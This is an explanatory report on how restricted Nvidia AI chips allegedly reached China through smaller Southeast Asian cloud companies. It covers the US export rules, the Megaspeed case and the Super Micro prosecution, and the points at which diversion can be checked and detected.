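# AI chip smuggling through smaller cloud providers, and how to detect it

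## How AI chips are sold, rented and restricted

AI chips, also called accelerators or GPUs (graphics processing units), are processors built to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, including the H100 and the newer B200. Since October 2022, US law has required a license to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and for most of that time the government has refused these licenses by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls.

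Restricted chips have reached China anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate in the hundreds of thousands by the end of 2025. In several of the largest alleged cases, the buyer on paper was a little-known cloud or server company in Southeast Asia. A cloud company buys computers and rents them out over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and a few others of similar size dominate the business. There are also many smaller clouds, including some that rent out little except AI chips, which the press often calls neoclouds. The alleged smuggling is usually called diversion, which means moving a legally sold chip to a destination or user for which nobody obtained the required license.

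### From the chip designer to the renting customer

Nvidia designs the H100, and a contract manufacturer makes it. Nvidia sells most of its data center chips to server makers such as Super Micro and Dell, which build them into complete computers and sell those under their own names. One Super Micro model holds eight H100s, according to *AI chip smuggling into China* (2023), an early study by Grunewald and Aird for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

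A small buyer usually gets its servers from a distributor, which buys them from Nvidia or a server maker and resells them in small quantities. A large buyer can order in bulk from the server maker or Nvidia. A cloud company also needs a building with enough electricity and cooling, and many smaller ones rent this space from a data center landlord. Customers then rent the chips, by the hour or on contracts of several years, and log in from wherever they are.

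Each company along this path knows little beyond the companies it deals with directly. Nvidia knows which server maker took the chips. The server maker knows the name on the purchase order, the delivery address and the declared end user, meaning the company that will ultimately possess and operate the machines. A distributor may know only the next buyer. The landlord can see which cabinets came in and left and how much power they draw, but ordinarily has no reason to ask who is logged in. The cloud company knows who pays the bill, though that customer may be renting on behalf of somebody else. The seller has to satisfy US export law before the server ships, but it tends to know little about the cloud company's customers.

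### What counts as a restricted chip

The October 2022 controls covered chips that matched or beat Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model, in both computing speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which Grunewald and Aird describe as versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links, for sale only in China.

A year later the US government closed that gap. The rule of October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the test of link speed and judged chips mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP:

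TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, hence the 2, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. An exporter adds up the result over every processing unit on the chip and, if the chip can work at several bit lengths, uses the highest total.

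A chip needs a license if its TPP is 4,800 or more, which it reaches at 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Lockwood, a reference site on supercomputing hardware, lists the H100 at 1,978.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and multiplying that by eight gives a TPP of about 15,800. TPP doesn't depend on the speed of the links between chips, so the H800, which has slower links, came under control along with the H100. BIS also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 needs a license if its density is 5.92 or more, so the controls also cover small chips with a lot of computing power for their size.

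Total processing performance (TPP) rates a single chip, so for a stockpile of mixed models analysts prefer the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. Epoch AI calculates it from how fast each chip computes with 8-bit numbers. By this measure, 400 of the older A100s equal 126 H100s, while one B200 counts as about 2.5. The number of chips in a shipment can therefore differ from its H100-equivalent by more than a factor of two, and reporters do not always specify which figure they are using.

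Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that complied with the existing controls. China imported almost $18 billion worth of them, about 220,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch's count, before the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement in April 2025. The US lifted the restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports itself, so any later shortage of H20s in China was not due to US law alone.

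### Why a buyer in Singapore could have what a buyer in China could not

BIS's 2023 rule applied the license requirement to countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China) and to two other groups, D:1 and D:4, with exceptions for some close partners. Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil were in none of these groups, so a locally owned company in any of the five could buy H100s without a US license for most of the period in which the alleged smuggling took place.

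In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have replaced the existing system with a broader, worldwide licensing scheme, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Singapore and Malaysia came under a license requirement only on November 19, 2026, when a new rule added them and three other countries. The stated reason was the risk of diversion, and sales to qualifying companies with US headquarters are exempt.

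Since November 17, 2023, selling advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has also required a license, wherever the company operates. The rule therefore covers a Chinese group's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur as well as its parent. After the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule, some exporters were unsure whether this requirement still applied. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes guidance of May 31, 2026, in which BIS stated that it did. US law also applies after the first sale. Sending a chip on from Malaysia to China is a re-export, which needs its own license.

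A Southeast Asian buyer who wanted chips for China therefore had to hide either that the chips would leave the country or that the company's real owner was Chinese. Either fact meant that the sale needed a license, which the government would probably have refused.

Once the chips are inside China, the legal risk largely disappears. Epoch AI states that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there. The hardware outlet GamersNexus interviewed middlemen, users and repair shops for *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) and came to the same view, that what Americans call a black market is simply a market in China. Neither source offers a legal opinion, and Beijing's limits on H20 imports show that Chinese rules can restrict particular models. But if they are broadly right, a reseller in Shenzhen can advertise openly and US officials cannot count on a Chinese prosecutor for help, so the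 useful checks all have to happen before the chips cross the border.

### Diversion, remote access and licensed sale

News reports about "China getting Nvidia chips" can refer to any of three arrangements, and the law treats them very differently.

Diversion occurs when, for example, a Malaysian cloud company buys a server for a data center near Kuala Lumpur and someone later ships it to Shanghai without a license. The seller no longer knows where the server is, and whoever holds it can keep using it for years, regardless of what the US government later decides.

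Remote access means using a server over the network without moving the hardware, as when a company in Shanghai rents time on a server near Kuala Lumpur. In April 2026, Epoch AI described this arrangement as generally permitted under US controls, subject to restrictions on certain uses and screening against sanctions lists, so it excluded remote access from its smuggling estimate. The November 2026 rule now requires a license for chips going to data centers that supply Chinese companies with computing above a set threshold. In announcing the rule, BIS (2026) wrote of bringing protections on remote access further into line with "existing controls on the physical shipment" of the same technology, which implies that the two had differed. Remote access is also easier to undo than a physical shipment, since the cloud provider can close an account.

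A licensed sale is a shipment to China that the US government has approved. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but the B200, which is two and a half times as fast as the H100, does not. The rule limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what US customers have received, and it requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export. The applicant must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The recipient must also run know-your-customer checks, which establish who its own customers are, to keep unauthorized parties off the machines.

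This channel covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for chips that are already abroad and for Chinese-owned buyers outside China. So the January rule did not legalize the Southeast Asian route, even for the H200, and a broker in Singapore who ships one onward without a license is still diverting it. The rule may have weakened the incentive to smuggle H200s, since a Chinese company with a realistic chance of a license has less reason to pay a smuggler, but the company has no such alternative for the B200.

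### Why a cloud company makes a plausible cover

Some alleged smuggling fronts have posed as businesses with little obvious need for AI chips. In a Florida case, prosecutors alleged that two men set up a fake real-estate company in Tampa as a front for shipping Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, a Fortune article that includes no reply from either man. A cloud company would not have to explain an order for 400 A100s as a real-estate company would, because buying AI chips by the thousand is its business.

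Grunewald and Aird anticipated this in 2023, when they described two ways to smuggle chips at scale. Smugglers could register many shell companies and have each place small orders with distributors. Or they could set up a few working cloud companies, order in bulk from Nvidia or the server makers, and send a large part of the chips on to China. Bulk sellers vet their buyers more strictly, but a single success yields far more chips. Grunewald and Aird guessed that smugglers would get about 20% less computing for their money than an ordinary buyer by using shell companies, and about 3% less by using cloud companies. Their ranges are wide, from under 1% to 96% and from under 1% to 41%, so the ranking of the two methods is more useful than the figures. Later estimates of the volume smuggled are far above theirs.

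The cloud in the second scenario is a real business with a website, staff and paying customers, but its stated main purpose is false. A suspicious investigator could open an account and rent a chip. Growth that would look odd in another industry can also have an innocent explanation here. A company founded last year may well place a nine-figure order this year if it has signed a large customer, and it may decline to name that customer for ordinary commercial reasons. The seller can inspect the cloud's accounts and its building and still not know who is renting the machines.

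The problem is hard because all of this is equally true of honest small clouds. A seller who turned away every young, fast-growing cloud with confidential customers would turn away much of the legitimate industry.

### Order, delivery, installation and use

A false claim about where chips are going can be checked at four points, by different people each time.

When a buyer places an order, the seller mostly checks documents. These cover who owns the buyer, how it will pay, which data center it has leased, and who will operate the goods, which the buyer declares in a signed end-user certificate. The checks sometimes work. US authorities alleged in March 2026 that three men had tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, using false end-user certificates and stand-in buyers in Thailand. Of those servers, 600 had chips that needed a license for China. One company's compliance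 checks stopped that order and a later attempt to buy 500 more, Gerut reports. One defendant's lawyer declined to comment, another defendant did not respond, and Gerut could not reach the third. However, court records show only the attempts that came to light, so they can't be used to work out how often forged papers pass.

Delivery is a chance to check the paperwork against a physical shipment. Freight records, customs entries and a signature at the loading dock can show whether the crates went to the declared address, but not whether they stayed there. A smuggler with a real data center has good reason to let the first delivery go as promised.

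After installation, an inspector can count the servers on site and compare serial numbers with the invoices. This provides stronger evidence, but only of what was there that day. Epoch AI quotes a press account of a broker, known only as William, whose $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia. Epoch still includes the order, at 2,400 chips, in a list of alleged diversions that excludes every attempt known to have failed.

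AI chips are used for years, and their use leaves traces in repair and software requests, network traffic and the identity of whoever is renting them. Nvidia told Gerut that it gives diverted systems no service or support and that diversion is therefore "a recipe for failure", but the company can withhold help only from systems it recognizes as diverted. Remote access can be detected only while the chips are in use. Even if the order is truthful, the delivery is prompt and the serial numbers are complete, the customer using the chips remotely may be in Beijing.

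## Megaspeed: more chips imported than inspectors counted

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware into Malaysia and Indonesia between 2023 and 2025 and rented computing capacity there to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. US investigators have been investigating it for possible smuggling since 2024, and Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. The case is hard to judge from outside because the company had working data centers and a paying customer, so missing chips may have been smuggled into China or may still be in storage in Malaysia, waiting to be installed.

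### From computer games to AI chips

Megaspeed was founded in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters summary of Singapore business filings. It began as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company that Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes as having ties to the state. In March 2023 it took the name Megaspeed and moved into AI computing under Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, so many reports say it was founded that year.

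Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of the company's creation, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today (2026). Megaspeed had no trading record in cloud computing for Nvidia to check at the time, and its 2023 accounts show no revenue. It advertises itself as an Nvidia Cloud Partner and went on to become Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

In 2024, Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million to $3 billion, its revenue from zero to $294 million, and its after-tax loss from $21,283 to $20 million. Yet its cash flow statement for the year records only $844,555 under investing activities. Credit from suppliers or advance payments from customers presumably financed most of the assets.

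Internal records point to Megaspeed's customers. Reuters reviewed 110 of the company's contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, and AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes them (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). One records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another records a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100. Both involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, and work out at about $3.45 million per system.

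*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, from Bloomberg's findings, that in November 2025 Megaspeed imported 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a Blackwell model, worth about $787 million. At that rate, a full rack of 72 chips costs about $3.2 million. If the "systems" in the Apex entries are racks of this kind, Alibaba's subsidiary was paying roughly the full price of the hardware in advance. That would let a company with $294 million in revenue buy hundreds of racks.

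The Apex agreements let Alibaba use chips in data centers abroad without buying them, which US rules generally permitted at the time. So the steep growth in Megaspeed's accounts had a plausible commercial source. But the deposits don't show that every chip stayed where Alibaba was supposed to be renting it.

### Who owned Megaspeed, and who ran it

If Megaspeed's real owner was Chinese, its purchases from mid-November 2023 on needed a US license, even if no chip ever left Malaysia.

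The company register lists Megaspeed's sole owner as Swiftdata, a Singapore company that was set up in October 2023 and gives its main activity as hosting services. The two firms' only listed officers are two Singapore citizens, a director and a company secretary, and Swiftdata shares an address with the secretary. Many small holding companies are set up this way, but few of them own $3 billion of assets.

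In late 2025, Nvidia said that Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. However, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records, describes a web of ultimate beneficial owners that "may have ties" to China. Nvidia's statement about shareholders and C4ADS's finding can both be true, because a beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if the register lists someone else.

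"May have ties" is a weak finding, though. A tie could be a former job, a relative, or a stake held for someone in Beijing, and these have very different legal consequences. The license requirement depends on where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

BIS published its rule on Chinese-owned companies in October 2023, and the rule took effect on November 17. Swiftdata was set up that same October. Its director had joined Megaspeed's board by mid-November, and at about the same time Alice Huang stepped down as managing director after eight months. These dates are consistent with a reshuffle meant to hide a Chinese owner from the new rule, but also with a genuine sale by a Chinese parent that could no longer use the business, which would have been lawful.

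Accounts differ on Alice Huang's role after that. According to a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026), US agents interviewed her as Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025. She had supposedly stepped down as managing director long before then. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. Singapore's authorities say she downplayed her role, according to *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026). By one person's account, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, instead described her in a 2026 call with a White House official as "not as important" in the company as she made out.

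Her importance affects how far anyone can trust Nvidia's vetting, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has admitted to an affair with her. He resigned over it in November 2026, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and Reuters could not verify it. The admission does not prove that Nvidia was more lenient with Megaspeed than with other customers, but it gives outsiders a reason to want a chip count from a source other than Nvidia.

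### The missing 50,000

Bloomberg's reporters made such a count from customs records in Malaysia and Indonesia. From the 2023 launch through November 2025, they found at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing 136,000 chips. More than half were Blackwell chips, according to Thairath Online. Nvidia had given US officials a figure of its own, and Bloomberg found it 50,000 short. Taking the customs total as the yardstick, the sum is:

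136,000 − 50,000 = 86,000

Nvidia could therefore account for about 86,000 chips, or 63% of what customs officers had recorded. The other 50,000 would provide 50,000 H100-equivalents of computing power if they were all H100s, or about 125,000 if they were all B200s.

Stanciuc describes Nvidia's figure of 86,000 as a count of the chips that its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, rather than the number inspectors saw. Nvidia depends on these partners to know where the chips went. If 50,000 chips were absent from its list, an inspector working from that list could confirm every entry and still miss more than a third of the chips.

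Something like this may have happened. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked the inventory and found everything where it should be. In December Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had since checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there.

### What could explain the gap

Storage is the explanation for the gap with the most direct support. Chips often arrive before the building that will power them is ready. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reported that US workers found Megaspeed's Nvidia orders still in boxes at Sedenak Tech Park, a data center site in Malaysia. Nvidia's statement about the extra warehouses would explain the whole gap if it covered all 50,000 chips, but Nvidia did not say how many it found there. Finding chips in a warehouse is also weak evidence that they will still be there a month later, since packed hardware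 is the easiest kind to ship elsewhere.

Electricity gives a rough check on how many of the chips could have been running. DayOne, a data center landlord, rented 18 megawatts to Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, according to Free Malaysia Today's *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (2026). A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 130 kilowatts, so 18 megawatts would run about 140 racks, or 10,000 chips. The full 136,000 would need more than ten times as much power, even though older models draw less.

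Megaspeed had other landlords, so this lease alone can't show how many chips it could run. All its leases together would show the maximum, and any chips beyond that number were in storage or somewhere else. Tom's Hardware reports that US officials noticed such a mismatch between Megaspeed's imports and its disclosed data centers.

Inspectors may also have missed some sites, as the later warehouse checks suggest Nvidia did in its first round. Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, which is harder to explain. Nvidia declined to comment on this to Bloomberg. An operator might not recognize the name Megaspeed if a subsidiary such as Speedmatrix signed the lease. The hardware might have left by the time anyone asked, or the list might have been wrong. If any of the 86,000 chips in Nvidia's count were supposed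 to be at those two operators but weren't there, the gap is larger than 50,000.

The import figure could be wrong too. Bloomberg combined the records of two countries, so a server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia would appear twice unless the reporters caught it. The import and inspection counts may also have used different units. In Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, two Blackwell chips and one Grace processor make up what Nvidia calls a superchip. If one count used superchips and the other used Blackwell chips, the first would be half the second for the same hardware. The import total includes more than 68,000 Blackwell chips, so if most came in this form, the mix-up alone could produce a gap of over 30,000.

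That is conjecture, and Nvidia said the hardware was in other warehouses, which doesn't sound like correcting a counting error. The true import total could also be higher than 136,000, which is a minimum and leaves out anything Megaspeed may have imported into Singapore or Thailand.

There is little evidence for another possible explanation, that Megaspeed resold chips lawfully, for example to a locally owned company in Indonesia. Reuters describes purchases, customer deposits, data center agreements and loans in Megaspeed's records, but no hardware resales. Megaspeed could prove a resale easily enough with an invoice and the new owner's address.

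The remaining possibility is diversion. Large-scale smuggling would produce a shortfall of this size, but so would a few full warehouses that nobody had told Nvidia about. Smuggling 50,000 chips would have meant moving a lot of heavy equipment. At 72 chips to a rack, they would fill nearly 700 racks, and a single rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, so the total could exceed 1,000 tonnes. Older servers with eight chips each are easier to handle, but there would be 6,250 of them.

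The internal records that Reuters reviewed do not show hardware reaching China. They also do not identify the end users of the computing power or show whether Chinese companies accessed it remotely. The lack of any recorded shipment to China is only weak evidence in Megaspeed's favor, because contract approvals are unlikely to mention an unlicensed shipment.

The gap shows that in 2025 Nvidia did not know how much of its hardware its largest customer in Southeast Asia had bought, but it is much weaker evidence about where the uncounted chips went. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead what the company calls a "comprehensive census" of its chips. If the lawyers match each serial number to a customs entry and a supplier's invoice, they could largely settle where the chips went. A simple headcount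 in late 2026 would be much less useful, because nobody could tell whether the chips counted were the ones that arrived in 2024.

### A $787 million delivery after the cut-off

The shipment of 17,544 GB300 chips is awkward for Nvidia because the chips entered Malaysia five months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. According to the joint statement from the Justice and Commerce departments, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia added Megaspeed to the list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement.

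Nvidia says its June 2025 ban covers every sale and delivery to Megaspeed and still applies. It says Commerce has since allowed it to send parts and replacement components. That exception can hardly cover the November shipment, which looks like complete new systems given its price of about $45,000 per chip.

The Reuters records suggest another route. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they include an $804 million order for GB300 hardware from a supplier with links to Inspur, a large Chinese server maker. The order and the import involve the same chip and differ in value by about 2%, so they may well be the same hardware, although the match is not proof. Reuters identifies one of Megaspeed's suppliers as Aivres Systems, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, which Washington blacklisted in 2023. Neither Aivres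 nor Inspur responded to Reuters. Nvidia told Reuters that it had no plans to sell to Aivres and had not finished vetting it.

If a server maker did supply the chips, the sale was not necessarily illegal. Nvidia's no-sell list is a company policy with no legal force. BIS had not blacklisted Megaspeed, and on paper the buyer was a Singapore-owned company that could buy GB300s without a license. A chip designer that wants to cut off a customer must therefore also stop its partners from selling to that customer. Here, either nobody told the supplier or the supplier sold the chips anyway.

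Nvidia's public signals at the time would not have led a reader to guess that a ban existed. In the same month as the shipment, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed and that the answer was no, which is compatible with a voluntary ban. A year later, Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner. Teter also gave the White House official a different reason for the break, the bad publicity around Alice Huang.

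### Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data center

In November 2026 Bloomberg found restricted chips in China, where the suspected smuggling route ends. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes loan documents from two companies that had installed Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data center called the Yangtze River Delta Project. Bloomberg links the site to Alice Huang and Megaspeed.

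One of the companies, Shanghai Shuoyao, borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank against its hardware. The bank's filings to Chinese regulators contain a serial number that identifies a GB300 NVL72, the rack with 72 chips. The other company, Shanghai Kezhan, whose parent is in Tokyo, described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency.

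This is strong evidence that Blackwell chips are in China, where exporting them has always required a US license. A bank that lends $14 million against machines has good reason to inspect them, though a borrower could in principle invent collateral. Nvidia can also check the serial number against its own records. The collateral was probably more than one rack, since $14 million would buy about four at the price in the Malaysian customs data.

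The link from these machines to Megaspeed is much weaker. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced the GB300 rack to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. Shanghai Shuoyao calls its ties to Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", which concedes that the two have done business but not that Megaspeed supplied the rack. Gigabyte's invoice would show the first buyer. If that was Megaspeed or one of its affiliates, investigators could trace a specific machine across the border, which would greatly strengthen the case. If not, the two companies got their hardware some other way, and the shared building may be a coincidence.

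The quantities also differ greatly. The one rack that the serial number identifies holds 72 chips, about 0.14% of the missing 50,000, and even ten such racks would account for less than 2%.

### Why the dollar totals differ

Totals in press reports on Megaspeed range from $2 billion to more than $13 billion, mostly because the reports measure different things. The $2 billion figure, which Tom's Hardware repeated in an article on Megaspeed's removal from a data center, is an estimate of the company's spending on AI processors. The New York Times later reported that a Megaspeed affiliate had bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026).

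| Total | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $2 billion | Spending on AI processors, an earlier estimate | Tom's Hardware |
| At least $4.6 billion | Imports into Malaysia and Indonesia, 2023 to November 2025 | Crypto News Navigator, from Bloomberg |
| At least $4.8 billion | Equipment purchases by an affiliate | EconoTimes, from The New York Times |
| $4.2 billion | Advance payments by Alibaba's Apex to Megaspeed and other companies | AsiaOne, from Reuters |
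| $13.3 billion | 110 internal contract approvals, 2024 and 2025 | AsiaOne, from Reuters |

The $13.3 billion figure is the easiest to misread because it combines equipment orders with deposits, loans and data center agreements. The same rack can be counted once when Megaspeed orders it and again when Alibaba puts down a deposit to use it. The total also includes about $300 million of cloud service agreements between Megaspeed's own Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Approval also doesn't mean the equipment was delivered. For these reasons, subtracting $4.6 billion from $13.3 billion does not give the value of missing chips.

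The $4.6 billion and the $4.8 billion may cover largely the same hardware, one counted from customs entries and the other from purchases. C4ADS also uses the $4.6 billion figure but credits it to press reports, so its study does not independently confirm the amount. The $787 million shipment arrived in the last month that Bloomberg's total covers, so adding it would probably count it twice.

Only the customs figure is much use for judging whether chips were diverted, because it is the only one that includes a chip count someone can compare with an inventory.

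### Investigations, a blacklisting and few charges

After the site visit in June 2025, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). As of November 11, 2026, no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported, according to the same article. In their November 17 statement, the two departments counted 17 defendants in six chip smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, but they referred only to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" when discussing Megaspeed.

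On November 23, BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies that need a license for any goods under US export rules. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) explains that the rule covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Speedmatrix, the owner Swiftdata and Alibaba's Apex. BIS will presume that it should deny their license applications. It cites a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion but does not assert that any diversion took place. An agency can list a company on a much lower standard of proof than a prosecutor needs in court.

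Some supporters of the listing doubted that it would work. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that BIS had left out a footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing US technology. Those goods matter here because contract manufacturers make Nvidia's chips abroad. BIS officials rejected his reading and argue that the existing rules on advanced chips already cover those made outside the United States, as Bloomberg reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

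As of November 24, Bot Mutiny had found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed. It also mentions none against Alice Huang, who is now in China, according to Bloomberg. A December 2026 indictment in the prosecution over Super Micro servers names Megaspeed.

Megaspeed has consistently said that it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls, and that it cooperated with the US inspections. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will use every legal avenue to defend itself. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed's services were permitted cloud activity. More recently, Nvidia said that it is cooperating with congressional investigations and has handed over documents about Megaspeed.

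Singapore's police confirmed in October 2025 that they had their own investigation into "suspected breaches of our domestic laws". The police specified domestic laws because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Sending a chip to China without a US license is therefore not enough to concern Singapore, though lying to a supplier about it might be. Singapore's home affairs ministry has denied investigating Alice Huang for links to Chinese intelligence. Liang (2026) reported in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that the Singaporean and US investigations were both still open on November 24. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong told reporters the same day that he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around US controls.

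Megaspeed's largest landlord had dropped it as a tenant by early November 2026, and DayOne ended its contracts with Speedmatrix in early December, both without waiting for the outcome. Racks that lose their power supply have to be moved, and unless somebody records the serial numbers as they leave, Megaspeed's chips will be harder to count next time.

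## The Super Micro prosecution: servers bought through a front company

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed a new indictment in *United States v. Liaw*, a criminal case over Super Micro servers with Nvidia chips. This is apparently the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026).

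The case began in March 2026 with three defendants. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of Super Micro. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun pleaded guilty in October, and the December indictment names Liaw, Chang and Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese electronics executive. Liaw denies the charges, and Chang and Shao are fugitives. Apart from what Sun has admitted, the account below consists of prosecutors' allegations, which no jury has heard yet.

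### The path of an order

The seller's side, which normally checks the buyer, started these orders, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China and directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors identify only as "Company-1", to order servers from Super Micro.

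Company-1 placed the orders in its own name and declared itself the end user. Its executives and the defendants allegedly prepared false records to support this claim so that Super Micro's compliance staff would approve the sales. Checks at the order stage rely on the buyer's answers to the seller's questions, and in this case people who worked for Super Micro allegedly helped prepare those answers.

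Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. The freight records up to this point would not have looked unusual. Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, though no one involved had a license to export them there.

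On paper, Company-1 also paid for the servers. The payments passed through New York banks, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the March indictment. The money presumably came from the Chinese customers originally, but prosecutors did not trace it to them in their March announcement.

### Company-1 and the $2.5 billion

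Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), citing unnamed sources, identifies Company-1 as OBON, a little-known company in Bangkok. As of that May report, US authorities had not publicly accused OBON of anything. Bloomberg could not reach the company for comment.

If Company-1 is OBON, it had a real connection to the cloud business. In 2024 OBON announced that it would put Nvidia servers in a small Bangkok data center to launch Siam AI, which later became Thailand's first official Nvidia Cloud Partner. Siam AI's chief executive, who also ran OBON until at least May 2024, told Bloomberg that Siam AI was not involved in any smuggling and imports chips for its own use. Siam AI has not explained its current relationship with OBON.

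Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, but some of them may have stayed where they were supposed to be. A person familiar with Siam AI's operations told Bloomberg that OBON was one of its suppliers, so at least part of OBON's stock may have gone to a working Thai cloud. Prosecutors specifically said in March that at least $510 million worth of servers had gone to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Many later reports give the $2.5 billion sales figure as the value of the smuggled goods. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) does so and attributes this to the December indictment.

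Prices from other cases allow a rough estimate of the number of servers. The three men accused of trying to buy 750 servers through Thailand in 2023 would have paid about $227,000 for each. Megaspeed's GB300 chips cost about $45,000 apiece at customs, or $360,000 for eight, the number in each server here. At these prices, $2.5 billion buys about 7,000 to 11,000 servers. The $510 million of spring shipments would be about 1,400 to 2,250 servers, containing 11,000 to 18,000 chips. The March indictment covers H100, H200 and B200 chips, whose prices differ a lot, so the true numbers could fall outside these ranges.

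Bloomberg found that OBON's server imports rose steeply in April and May 2025. At the time, the AI Diffusion Rule was still due to require US permits for AI chip sales to Thailand. An honest Thai cloud company would also have hurried to buy before the rule took effect, so a seller could not have told from the rush alone that anything was wrong.

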